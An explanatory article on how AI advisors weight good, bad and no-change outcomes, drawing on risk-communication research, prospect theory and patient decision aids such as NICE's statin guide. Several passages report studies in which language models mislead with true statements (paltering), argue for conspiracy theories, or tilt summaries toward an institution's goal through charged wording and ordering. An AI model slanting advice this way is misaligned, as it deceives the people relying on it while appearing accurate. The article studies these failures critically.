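# How AI advisors present good outcomes, bad outcomes and no change

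## What does it mean to give each outcome its due weight?

Many people now ask AI systems for advice about their own lives, such as whether to start a treatment, make an investment or leave a job. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people sought this kind of guidance. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. A choice in any of these fields can turn out well, turn out badly or change very little, and an advisor has to decide how much to say about each possibility. Under the principle of symmetric communication, the advisor gives equally likely outcomes comparable emphasis unless a stated reason, such as irreversible harm, justifies a difference.

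### One question, two answers

Take someone who asks an AI advisor whether to leave a salaried job and start a business. Suppose that five results are possible after two years, each with a probability of 20%. The business thrives, makes a small profit, breaks even, makes a small loss, or fails and takes the person's savings with it. Real odds are never so neat, but even odds make a lopsided answer easy to spot. Here is one:

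> If the business takes off, you could earn several times your salary and work for yourself. If it fails, you could lose all your savings and spend years recovering from the mistake. Only you can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

And here is another:

> Five results are about equally likely. The business could thrive and pay you several times your salary. It could turn a small profit and add to your savings. It could break even and leave your savings where they are. It could run a small loss and cost you some savings. Or it could fail and cost you all your savings.

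The first answer leaves out the most likely outcome, ending up fairly close to the starting point, which has a 60% chance. It looks fair because it has one sentence of hope and one of warning, both true and equally long. But the reader comes away thinking that the choice lies between wealth and ruin, which together have only a 40% chance. Since the answer gives no numbers, the reader may also guess that each has about a 50% chance. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) cites earlier research in which people who divided a question into two sides drifted toward giving each equal weight.

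Paltering means misleading people on purpose with true statements, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists it among the ways language models show disregard for the truth. The first answer doesn't require any intent to mislead, since a system that simply favored the most striking results would produce the same text. Either way, checking each sentence for accuracy will not catch the problem. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories while restricting it to true claims. The effect was about two-thirds smaller than in their earlier experiments without that restriction, but participants' belief in the conspiracy still rose by 8%. The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support, and suggest that the two may be only weakly linked.

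### Outcomes and emphasis

An outcome distribution is the set of possible outcomes of a choice, each with its probability. The example has five outcomes, and their probabilities add up to 100%. An upside outcome leaves the person clearly better off than they are now, a downside outcome leaves them clearly worse off, and a null outcome, such as breaking even, leaves them about where they were. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgment. For someone with $50,000 in the bank, an advisor could reasonably count a profit of $200 over two years as null.

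Emphasis share is the fraction of an answer's text about outcomes that describes one particular outcome. In the first answer above, success and failure get 18 words each, so each has an emphasis share of 50% and the other three outcomes have none. The closing sentence doesn't count because it describes no outcome. In the second answer, each outcome gets 11 of the 55 words, or 20%, which happens to equal its probability.

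Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, use a similar measure for political questions. They asked eight language models about 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and measured the share of each response that went to each argument. They stress that a response can include several viewpoints and get its facts right but still favor one side through the space, order or framing it gives the arguments. Emphasis share measures only length, so an answer can give each outcome the right share and still open with the worst one.

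Political arguments, however, have no probabilities to show how much space each one deserves. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had to use a professional debater's list of key points for both sides as their standard of comparison. Outcomes are easier to judge when the evidence supports a probability for each one, because we can compare each outcome's share of the emphasis with its probability.

### Two senses of "null"

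"Nothing happened" can mean that the person's situation did not change, or that the choice led to the same result as not acting would have. People easily confuse these two meanings, even though they can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose someone with a cold takes a remedy and feels well a week later. Their condition has improved a lot, but if the cold would have passed in a week anyway, the remedy had no effect. If a patient with a steadily worsening disease takes a drug and stays exactly as ill as before, the drug has had a large effect even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

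The same difference appears in the business example. Suppose the person would have saved $10,000 by staying in the job for those two years. If the business breaks even, their savings are where they started, which is a null outcome, but they have $10,000 less than if they had stayed. An advisor who says "you would be no worse off" is right only in comparison with the present. The term "null outcome" refers only to that comparison. For the comparison with staying, it is safer to say in full that an action has no effect compared with not acting.

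Designers of patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments, have debated whether every aid should include the option of doing nothing. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles for the body that sets standards for these aids. They define balance as a complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options, which may include doing nothing. Designers were still debating whether to offer that option in every aid, since for some conditions it would be odd to suggest it. The paper sensibly proposes that an aid can describe the consequences of doing nothing without presenting it as a reasonable choice. Without that description, a patient cannot tell a drug that does nothing from one that holds a disease in check. Similarly, if an advisor leaves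 out the outcome of no change, the person with the business idea cannot see what the job would have brought in.

### Four faults that look alike

An answer can give someone the wrong picture of their prospects in at least four ways. The examples all come from the business case.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong probability | "You have an even chance of building a thriving business," when the chance is 20%. |
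| Omitted outcome | The answer covers success and ruin and never mentions breaking even. |
| Disproportionate space | All five outcomes appear, but ruin gets a paragraph and the other four share a sentence. |
| Charged wording | "You would be gambling away your family's future," where "you could lose your savings" would do. |

A wrong probability is an error in the forecast, while the other mistakes are errors in presentation. If an advisor wrongly puts the chance of thriving at 50% and spends half its answer on thriving, it has presented its estimate faithfully, so it needs a better forecast rather than a rewritten answer. An advisor can also get all five probabilities right and still produce the first answer.

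Omission deserves separate treatment because readers are so bad at noticing it, though it could be considered an extreme case of disproportionate space, with an emphasis share of zero. If an advisor leaves out the possibility of breaking even, the reader has no reason to ask about it, whereas even half a line would let them ask for more.

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. The people who read only one side rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and they were somewhat more confident in their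 recommendations (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group, 55% favored merging. Support for merging was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the case for it and 32 points lower among people who read only the case against.

More encouragingly, when some participants later read the arguments they had missed, their overall support for merging returned to about the control group's level. The school story gave arguments without probabilities, and nobody's own savings were at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to an AI advisor. But someone reading an AI advisor's answer can also be missing information, and the remedy is still to supply it.

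Disproportionate space is easiest to see when someone has counted both the events and the words about them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths in the United States in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes in the analysis but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. All three outlets covered heart disease, and the mismatch would exist even if every report were accurate.

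Charged wording can slant an answer even when the answer includes every fact. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language models sets of six facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. They gave neutral instructions in one version and, in the other, had the model work for an institution with an aim, such as getting more families to enroll in a health plan. Even when working for an institution, the models included about 99% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But all 12 shifted their wording toward the institution's aim. One, for example, described the $8,900 that a family might have to pay in a year as "just $8,900." Eleven models also moved favorable facts forward, and seven changed how much text each side received.

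Two annotators then compared pairs of summaries without knowing which instructions had produced each one. For the pairs with the largest measured shifts, 28 of 50 judgments picked the institution's version as giving a rosier impression than the facts warranted. For the pairs with the smallest shifts, 7 of 50 did. The check was small, and an ordinary advisor has no enrollment target. Still, the experiment clearly separates a misleading impression from missing or wrong facts, because nearly all of these summaries would have passed a check of their facts against a list.

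### Why symmetry is not equal space

The five outcomes in the example deserve similar space because they are equally likely. Suppose instead that thriving had a 2% chance and the other four outcomes had 24.5% each. An answer that still gave each outcome a fifth of its text would give thriving ten times the space its probability warrants and make it seem much more likely than it is. This is false balance, which means presenting outcomes or claims as equal when the evidence shows they are not.

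The term comes from criticism of journalism. The standard example is a program that gives a climate scientist and a climate change denier the same airtime. *A dangerous balancing act* points out that this bias usually arises from an attempt to avoid bias, and quotes Boyce Rensberger's view that balanced coverage of science means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence." Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) describe the same remedy in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, where journalists give each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it. For outcomes, the weight depends on probability instead of evidence. A 2% chance of riches and a 2% chance of a modest windfall then get similar treatment, and so do a 24.5% chance of a small gain and a 24.5% chance of a small loss.

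Koehler's experiments are a reason to doubt that it is enough to give every outcome the same space and print the probabilities alongside. Participants saw a table with the exact number of critics who had liked, disliked or felt lukewarm about a film, and then estimated its overall score. Some also read one excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. These participants distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them, although they had the same table as everyone else. The effects were modest, between 0.29 and 0.59 standard deviations across three versions, and largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. In a further study, on economists' views of policy questions, seeing one comment from each side made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy, even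 where about 90% of them agreed. These studies tested experts' opinions rather than outcomes, but readers may well give a full paragraph on a 2% chance more weight than the "2%" printed next to it.

The standards for decision aids leave some room for this mistake. Abhyankar and colleagues propose defining an unbiased presentation as one that places "equal weight on positive and negative information." That works well enough when benefits and harms are about equally likely, but for a treatment that helps 1 patient in 100 and causes nausea in 40, equal weight taken literally would be false balance. The same definition requires that people be able to process the information without bias, which arguably rules out the literal reading.

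Another weakness of equal space is that it depends on how the advisor divides the possibilities. If the advisor splits "the business fails" into lost savings, unpaid debts and a gap in the person's employment record, the list grows from five entries to seven. With equal space for each entry, failure takes up 43% of the answer, though its probability is still 20%.

Matching space to probability exactly would also be silly, because an outcome with a 2% chance would get only two words in a 100-word answer. Our World in Data does not ask newspapers to match the distribution of deaths, only to be less skewed. Some outcomes also take longer to explain than others. "You break even" is three words, but explaining how a personal loan guarantee can wipe out someone's savings takes thirty. So "comparable emphasis" has to be a loose standard, and any numerical score for balance must allow for that.

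Giving each outcome its due weight is harder in a short answer. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that with a limit of 1,000 words, no model included more than 58.4% of the key points on their list, and tighter limits lowered that figure further. An advisor limited to 50 words has to drop some outcomes or merge them. Merging is usually better. For example, the advisor could say, "There is a three in five chance that your savings end up near where they are now, a one in five chance that the business thrives, and a one in five chance that you lose everything you saved." This doesn't distinguish a small profit from a small loss, but it covers the whole distribution in 38 words, nine fewer than the answer that mentioned only wealth and ruin.

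## Why do vivid extremes sway people more than their probability warrants?

Even when an advisor describes every outcome accurately and in proportion, the reader may still think mostly about the best and the worst. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s and traced it to memory, emotion and the way people handle small probabilities. Some of their best-known findings have held up better than others.

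### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events are usually easier to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for errors in how people judge the frequency of causes of death. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more people in the United States, and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students picked stroke, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times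 as many people. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. One group was first told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. Its average estimates were 8,441 deaths for homicide and 10,668 for stroke, when the true figures were 18,860 and 209,100. The group underestimated both, but homicide by much less. Whatever the type of cause, people tended to guess too high if it was rare and too low if it was common. The claim that they "overestimate" dramatic deaths therefore means that their guesses for homicide were high compared with those for other causes about as common.

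The researchers suspected that uneven news coverage distorted people's beliefs about how common different causes of death were. Suicide killed more people than homicide, but the newspapers they checked gave homicide 15 times as much space. This explanation then became a standard textbook example.

The finding that people overestimate dramatic causes of death compared with quiet ones has not replicated well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the 1978 data and two later data sets from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes more coverage than their frequency warranted, but only in the original data did people overestimate them compared with quiet causes. Across the three data sets, the evidence favored no such difference by about 7 to 1. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends and acquaintances much more closely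 than they did media coverage. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from sources they consider unrepresentative. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who discounts a newspaper in this way might still trust an AI advisor's answer about their own case.

A broader set of events gave a different result. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu asked people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks, leaving 78. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46), and they overestimated murder by a factor of 159. Rarity may explain part of the correlation, because people tend to overestimate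 the frequency of anything rare, and murder is far rarer than a headache. Pachur's analysis adjusted for how common each cause was.

### Remembering and imagining extremes

Gambling games avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets the odds. In 2014 Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch had people choose repeatedly between a sure result and a gamble whose odds they learned from experience. Some rounds offered a sure gain of 20 points or a gamble that paid 40 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Other rounds offered the same choice with losses. With practice, people gambled more on gains and less on losses. They behaved as if the 40-point gain and the 40-point loss, the best and worst results in the game, counted for more than the zeros.

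Lieder and colleagues recount that the same team then tested people's memory. Most people thought of the 40-point result first, although zero had come up just as often. They also judged the 40-point loss more frequent than zero. Those who recalled the big gain first took more gambles on gains. The pattern held when the experimenters added 40 points to every result so that nobody could lose anything. A result therefore only has to be extreme compared with the other possible results. Zero was the null outcome in this game, so people were neglecting it even at equal odds. However, the stakes were only points, and a link between memory and choice doesn't prove that one causes the other.

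People can also give too much weight to events they have only imagined. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Imagining having the illness made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

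This second result matters for null outcomes because they offer so little to picture. If an answer describes the day the bank takes the house and then adds "or you might break even", the reader can imagine the loss much more easily than breaking even. Asking the reader to imagine breaking even may not help unless the answer supplies details, such as the same rent, the same savings and two years of work behind them.

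### Emotion and small chances

People can also know a probability and barely respond to it, which researchers call probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money, but when each had only a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss.

They also asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock that was painful but harmless. The table gives the median answers.

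| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The students' prices for the money followed the odds fairly closely, but raising the chance of a shock from 1% to 99% raised the price by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute this to people responding to how an outcome feels, and to the thought of a shock being nearly as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues more generally that theories of risky choice have given emotion too small a role.

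Emotion may not be the explanation, though. *Valuing Money and Things* attributes the difference to arithmetic. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no number to multiply for a shock, or for many outcomes that arouse little feeling. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries with real electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people in other studies had weighted the probabilities of losing money. If strong feeling alone made people less sensitive to probability, real shocks should have made them less sensitive than monetary losses did. The conclusion for an advisor is much the same under either explanation. Pain, nausea and a lost career are not sums of money, so readers may well react to a 1% chance of them almost as they would to a much larger chance.

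### How much weight a 2% chance gets

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes the treatment of small chances with a formula. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which measures how much the outcome counts in the choice:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman used people's choices between gambles to estimate γ at 0.61 for gains. For a 2% chance, p^γ is then about 0.092 and (1 − p)^γ about 0.988. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.61, is about 1.134, and 0.092 divided by 1.134 is 0.081. A 2% chance of a thriving business would therefore count in the decision like a chance of about 8%. Large probabilities shrink, so a 99% chance counts like 91%. These weights describe how people choose, not what they believe, so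 someone can read "2%," remember it correctly and still choose as though it were 8%.

The 1992 version also ranks the outcomes, which changes their weights in the business example, where all five had a 20% chance. Thriving is the best outcome, so it gets the full weight of a 20% chance, which is 26%. The chance of making at least a small profit is 40%, which has a weight of 37%. The small profit gets that 37% minus thriving's 26%, or 11%. For losses, where the estimate of γ is 0.69, failure gets 26% and the small loss 13%. According to the theory, the extremes count about twice as much as equally likely outcomes nearer the middle.

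In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) changed an outcome's rank and measured whether its weight changed too. The relative weights moved by no more than 3% in either direction, and the researchers found no evidence that rank had even a modest effect. This result seriously weakens the claim that an outcome gains weight simply by being the best or the worst, at least when people read the odds. It does not settle whether people overweight small probabilities.

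People in the point-gambling games learned the odds by playing. Lieder and colleagues note that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience, partly because they may never see the rare event happen, and to overweight them when they read the probabilities. AI advisors describe odds in words, so the people they advise are more likely to overweight rare events.

### The same odds as gains or as losses

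Readers' choices can also change when the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment on gain-loss framing, published in 1981, students read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A. Another group of 155 read about the same two programs, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

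Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to people preferring a sure gain but gambling to avoid a loss. Part of it may also come from omission. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out the survivors. An advisor can avoid choosing between the two by stating both numbers. The framing of a question can affect AI models' answers as well as people's.

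### When it makes sense to think about extremes

Lieder and colleagues defend giving extra thought to extremes as a sensible use of limited time rather than a mistake. They treat thinking about a decision as imagining a few possible outcomes, which they call samples, and averaging how good or bad these are. Because there is time for only a few, it matters which outcomes a person imagines.

Their main example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Playing has a 5/6 chance of a thrill, which they score at 1 point, and a 1/6 chance of death, which they score at minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would have to imagine 51 outcomes to be 99.99% sure of thinking about death and declining to play. For a one-in-a-million disaster, a possible result of riding a motorcycle without a helmet, imagining almost 700,000 outcomes would give only an even chance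 of considering it.

Lieder and colleagues instead propose "utility-weighted sampling", in which the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its value lies from the average. In Russian roulette, death then comes to mind first more than 99.99% of the time. To compensate for oversampling extremes, the method gives each extreme sample less weight in the final average, but this correction is incomplete when there are few samples. A single sample makes Russian roulette look about six times as bad as it is on average, but it is enough for the person to make the right choice and decline.

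To apply the same rule to the business example, suppose that thriving is worth 10 points, a small profit 1, breaking even 0, a small loss −1 and failure −10. The average is zero. Thriving and failure would then each come to mind 45% of the time, and the small profit and small loss about 5% each. Breaking even would never come to mind, however many samples the person took. Two samples would both be extremes 83% of the time, so an advisor that wrote down the first two outcomes that came to mind would often produce an answer about wealth and ruin, like the lopsided one in the previous section.

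Omitting an outcome that is no better or worse than average does little harm to the choice itself, because such an outcome gives no reason to choose either way. But people also ask for advice to help them plan, and someone who has never considered breaking even will plan badly for it. Lieder and colleagues accept this tradeoff, arguing that the mind gives up some accuracy in its beliefs to make better decisions.

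There is also a technical objection. Lieder and colleagues derived their rule by assuming a large number of samples, although their defense depends on people having only a few. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, worked out a rule for small numbers too. If the average value is zero, they multiply the original sampling weight by

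√((1 + |u|√s) / (|u|√s))

where |u| is the size of the outcome's value and s is the number of samples. With two samples, this multiplies the weight of an outcome worth 0.1 by about 2.8 and leaves an outcome worth 10 almost unchanged. With 100 samples, the first figure falls to 1.4. A person in a hurry should therefore still favor extremes, but should think about mild outcomes more than the original rule allows.

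The bias could be rational if people can imagine only a few outcomes, but nobody knows whether their limits are really this tight. Lieder and colleagues warn that nobody has independently measured how much time or effort it takes to imagine one more outcome. If it takes very little, people should imagine many more, and their biases should be smaller than they are.

Limited time is a much weaker excuse for an AI advisor. A language model can list dozens of outcomes before it answers, and in Lieder and colleagues' model the overestimation of an extreme event's frequency is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so it is a hundredth as large with 100 samples as with one. The advisor may still have good reason to devote most of its effort to the possibility of ruin, since a mistake there can do serious harm. But it should correct for that focus before writing the answer, because a reader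 who sees only the dramatic possibilities, without their probabilities, cannot.

Readers still have limited time, however. If they will remember only one or two points from an answer, a catastrophe they could prevent should probably be one of them. This is a better reason than caution alone to make the exception for irreversible harm, but it only justifies mentioning the catastrophe prominently, not exaggerating its probability.

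### Does AI advice reach decisions?

All this would matter little if people ignored AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether people follow it, with 2,302 participants in the United Kingdom. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Eight groups discussed a personal matter concerning health, careers or relationships. Across these groups, the researchers varied the model's instructions on safety, how actionable its advice should be and its use of the participant's personal details. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies and interests.

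Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had received personal advice reported following it. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% reported following even advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes.

People who received advice on a personal matter were not measurably happier than a control group who chatted about hobbies. They scored slightly lower on well-being right after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

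These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some participants may have been inclined to say yes. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, and most of the problems were everyday ones. The trial is good evidence that AI advice influences what people do, but it doesn't show how much difference a lopsided answer would make, because the researchers did not vary how the model covered good, bad and unremarkable outcomes.

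AI advice can also reduce people's biases. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) tested 3,793 adults in the UK and US on four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias, such as the reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. Participants either had no AI help, could click for advice, saw it automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice improved some decisions, but its effect depended on how it was presented and which bias was involved. None of the scenarios tested how extreme outcomes sway people.

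Summaries provide more direct evidence about slanted text. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models by having them summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labeled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, but rarely from positive to negative or the reverse. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models flattened the tone more often than they heightened it. In about 6% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning of the original than to its middle.

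The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues), covers five model families and puts the share of changed labels at 26.42%. It adds a test with readers, who were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, where summaries toned down praise. A summary is also shorter than a review and may leave out small complaints, so a change in tone is only one possible cause. Still, readers' decisions about the same product changed with the text.

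## What does research on communicating risk recommend?

Medicine has detailed advice on how to describe outcomes fairly, because doctors often know the effects of a treatment only as probabilities. Much of it informs the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which come from a group that researchers founded in 2003. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, recall a concern at the time that developers could use decision aids to present biased information. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, describe the latest version, which draws on votes by 202 patients, clinicians, researchers and policy makers from 26 countries. This version has seven criteria that define a decision aid, ten that are necessary to reduce biased decisions and 54 that may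 improve an aid's quality.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the evidence on how to present numbers. It is a consensus of 14 experts rather than a systematic review, and the evidence is much stronger for some practices than for others.

### A worked example

NICE's *Should I take a statin?* (2023) follows most of the recommended practices. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, wrote this aid for people who have never had heart disease or a stroke. Statins are daily tablets that lower cholesterol. If 100 people with an estimated 10% risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years take a statin, about 90 will avoid both, as they would have without it. Another 4 will avoid both because of the statin, and 6 will get heart disease or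 have a stroke anyway.

NICE divides the side effects the same way. About 28 of 100 people on a statin get muscle pain, but 26 of them would have had it anyway. Five develop type 2 diabetes, including four who would have developed it without the drug. The table below arranges these figures as a fact box, which shows what happens to the same number of people with and without a treatment.

| Outcome | Of 100 people without a statin | Of 100 people with a statin | Difference | Period |
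|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease or stroke | 10 | 6 | 4 fewer | 10 years |
| Muscle pain | 26 | 28 | 2 more | Extra cases mostly in the first year |
| Type 2 diabetes | 4 | 5 | 1 more | Mostly 4 to 5 years |

Readers tend to find this kind of layout fair. Abhyankar and colleagues compared ten studies that asked people whether a decision aid was balanced. Between 71% and 96% of people said yes for the six aids that showed the options side by side, compared with 48% and 57% for the two that clearly did not. These ratings have limited value, however, because people are bad at noticing what an aid leaves out, as the school merger experiment showed.

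### The people for whom nothing changes

For 96 of the 100 people, the statin makes no difference to whether they get heart disease or have a stroke. The total changes if "nothing happened" means no change from their present situation. By that measure, 94 people have a null outcome because they stay free of both conditions, and 6 have a downside outcome. The 94 include the 4 people who benefit, since the drug kept them well. Nobody has an upside outcome, because a preventive drug can at most keep healthy people healthy.

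Side effects may reduce the figure of 96 slightly. If three further people get the extra muscle pain and diabetes, 93 fare the same either way on all three outcomes. If only people who also benefit get these side effects, the figure stays at 96. The range is rough because the figures cover different periods and NICE has no precise figures for problems such as headaches and constipation. All 100 people also have to take a tablet every day.

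Hoeldke and Muehlhauser (1999), in *Evidence-based Consumer Health Information*, complained that studies of how to communicate treatment results had concentrated on the benefits. They wanted "equal emphasis" on people who are likely to benefit and people who are unlikely to benefit or likely to be harmed. This would improve on an answer that never mentions the 96 who don't benefit, but taken literally, it would still give half the emphasis to the 4 who do. It also groups people whom the drug doesn't affect with people whom it harms, which could make a treatment look more dangerous than it is.

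Mayo Foundation's *Should I take statins?* (2010) explicitly states how many people do not benefit. In its version for people at high risk, 50 of 100 would have a heart attack within ten years without a statin. With one, 12 of those 50 avoid it, and according to a caption, 88 people "experienced NO BENEFIT." The caption is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the drug failed 88 times. It failed to prevent 38 heart attacks, and the other 50 people would not have had one in those ten years anyway. NICE's three groups make this distinction clear, but NICE doesn't give a total for the two groups for whom the drug changes nothing. An advisor could give both the total and the separate groups: "A statin makes no difference for 96 of 100 people: 90 would have stayed well anyway, and 6 fall ill despite taking it."

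Even approved decision aids often leave out some possibilities. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, picked 20 aids at random from an IPDAS-approved list and drew each decision as a tree, with a branch for every possibility. Twelve of the 20 aids never discussed some of the branches. Several options were also grouped under a single heading such as "do not take", so a patient could not see what each would lead to.

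### Number needed to treat

Doctors often summarize a treatment's benefit as the number needed to treat, or NNT. This is the number of people who must have the treatment for one of them to benefit. To calculate it, divide 1 by the reduction in risk:

NNT = 1 / (0.10 − 0.06) = 25

For one person to avoid heart disease or stroke, 25 people have to take a statin for ten years. Of the other 24, on average 22.5 would have stayed well without it and 1.5 fall ill despite taking it.

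The NNT doesn't show that last step, and patients often fill it in wrongly. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, describes a study in which people commonly thought an NNT of 17 meant that one person is saved and the other 16 have a heart attack. Hoeldke and Muehlhauser recommended the NNT in 1999, but in 2013 Trevena and colleagues cited several studies suggesting that patients understand it poorly and that it may make a treatment seem more effective.

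Experts can also misinterpret the number needed to treat (NNT). In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) discuss an analysis of exercise for depression with an NNT of about four, and write that one person in four improves meaningfully and three do not. This is true only if nobody would have improved without exercise. If one in four would have, then two in four improve with exercise, and the NNT is still four. It is safer to report how many people improve with treatment and how many improve without it.

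### Absolute numbers before relative ones

An absolute risk is the proportion of people something happens to, such as 10 in 100. A relative risk compares one risk with another. In the example, a statin lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, which is an absolute reduction of 4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40%.

NICE's figures for other patients show that the same relative reduction can mean different absolute benefits. A statin lowers an 8% risk to 5% and a 40% risk to 25%. An advisor could truthfully tell both groups that the drug "cuts your risk by 37.5%", but it helps 3 in 100 people in the first group and 15 in 100 in the second.

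Trevena and colleagues report that relative figures make changes in risk seem bigger and leave people with a poorer understanding of them. In 1995, for example, doctors in the UK received letters warning that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%, and the media reported the same figure. The absolute increase was 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, recount that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

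Mixing the two kinds of number can tilt an answer even further. Brown and de Barra use the term "mismatched reporting" for describing benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones, and they cite research that found it in about half of cancer screening guidelines. NICE's figures could support a slanted answer in either direction:

> A statin cuts your risk of heart disease or stroke by 40%, and it causes muscle pain in only 2 people in 100.

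> A statin helps only 4 people in 100, and it doubles the risk of severe muscle damage.

Both are accurate. The risk of severe muscle damage doubles, from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. An advisor can avoid the mismatch by giving the starting risk and the absolute change for every outcome, good or bad.

### The same denominator and time period

Readers can't tell from a bare percentage which people it applies to, or over what period. Trevena and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have a problem, but some patients may think the figure refers to their own sexual encounters. "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" is harder to misread because it includes both the group and the period.

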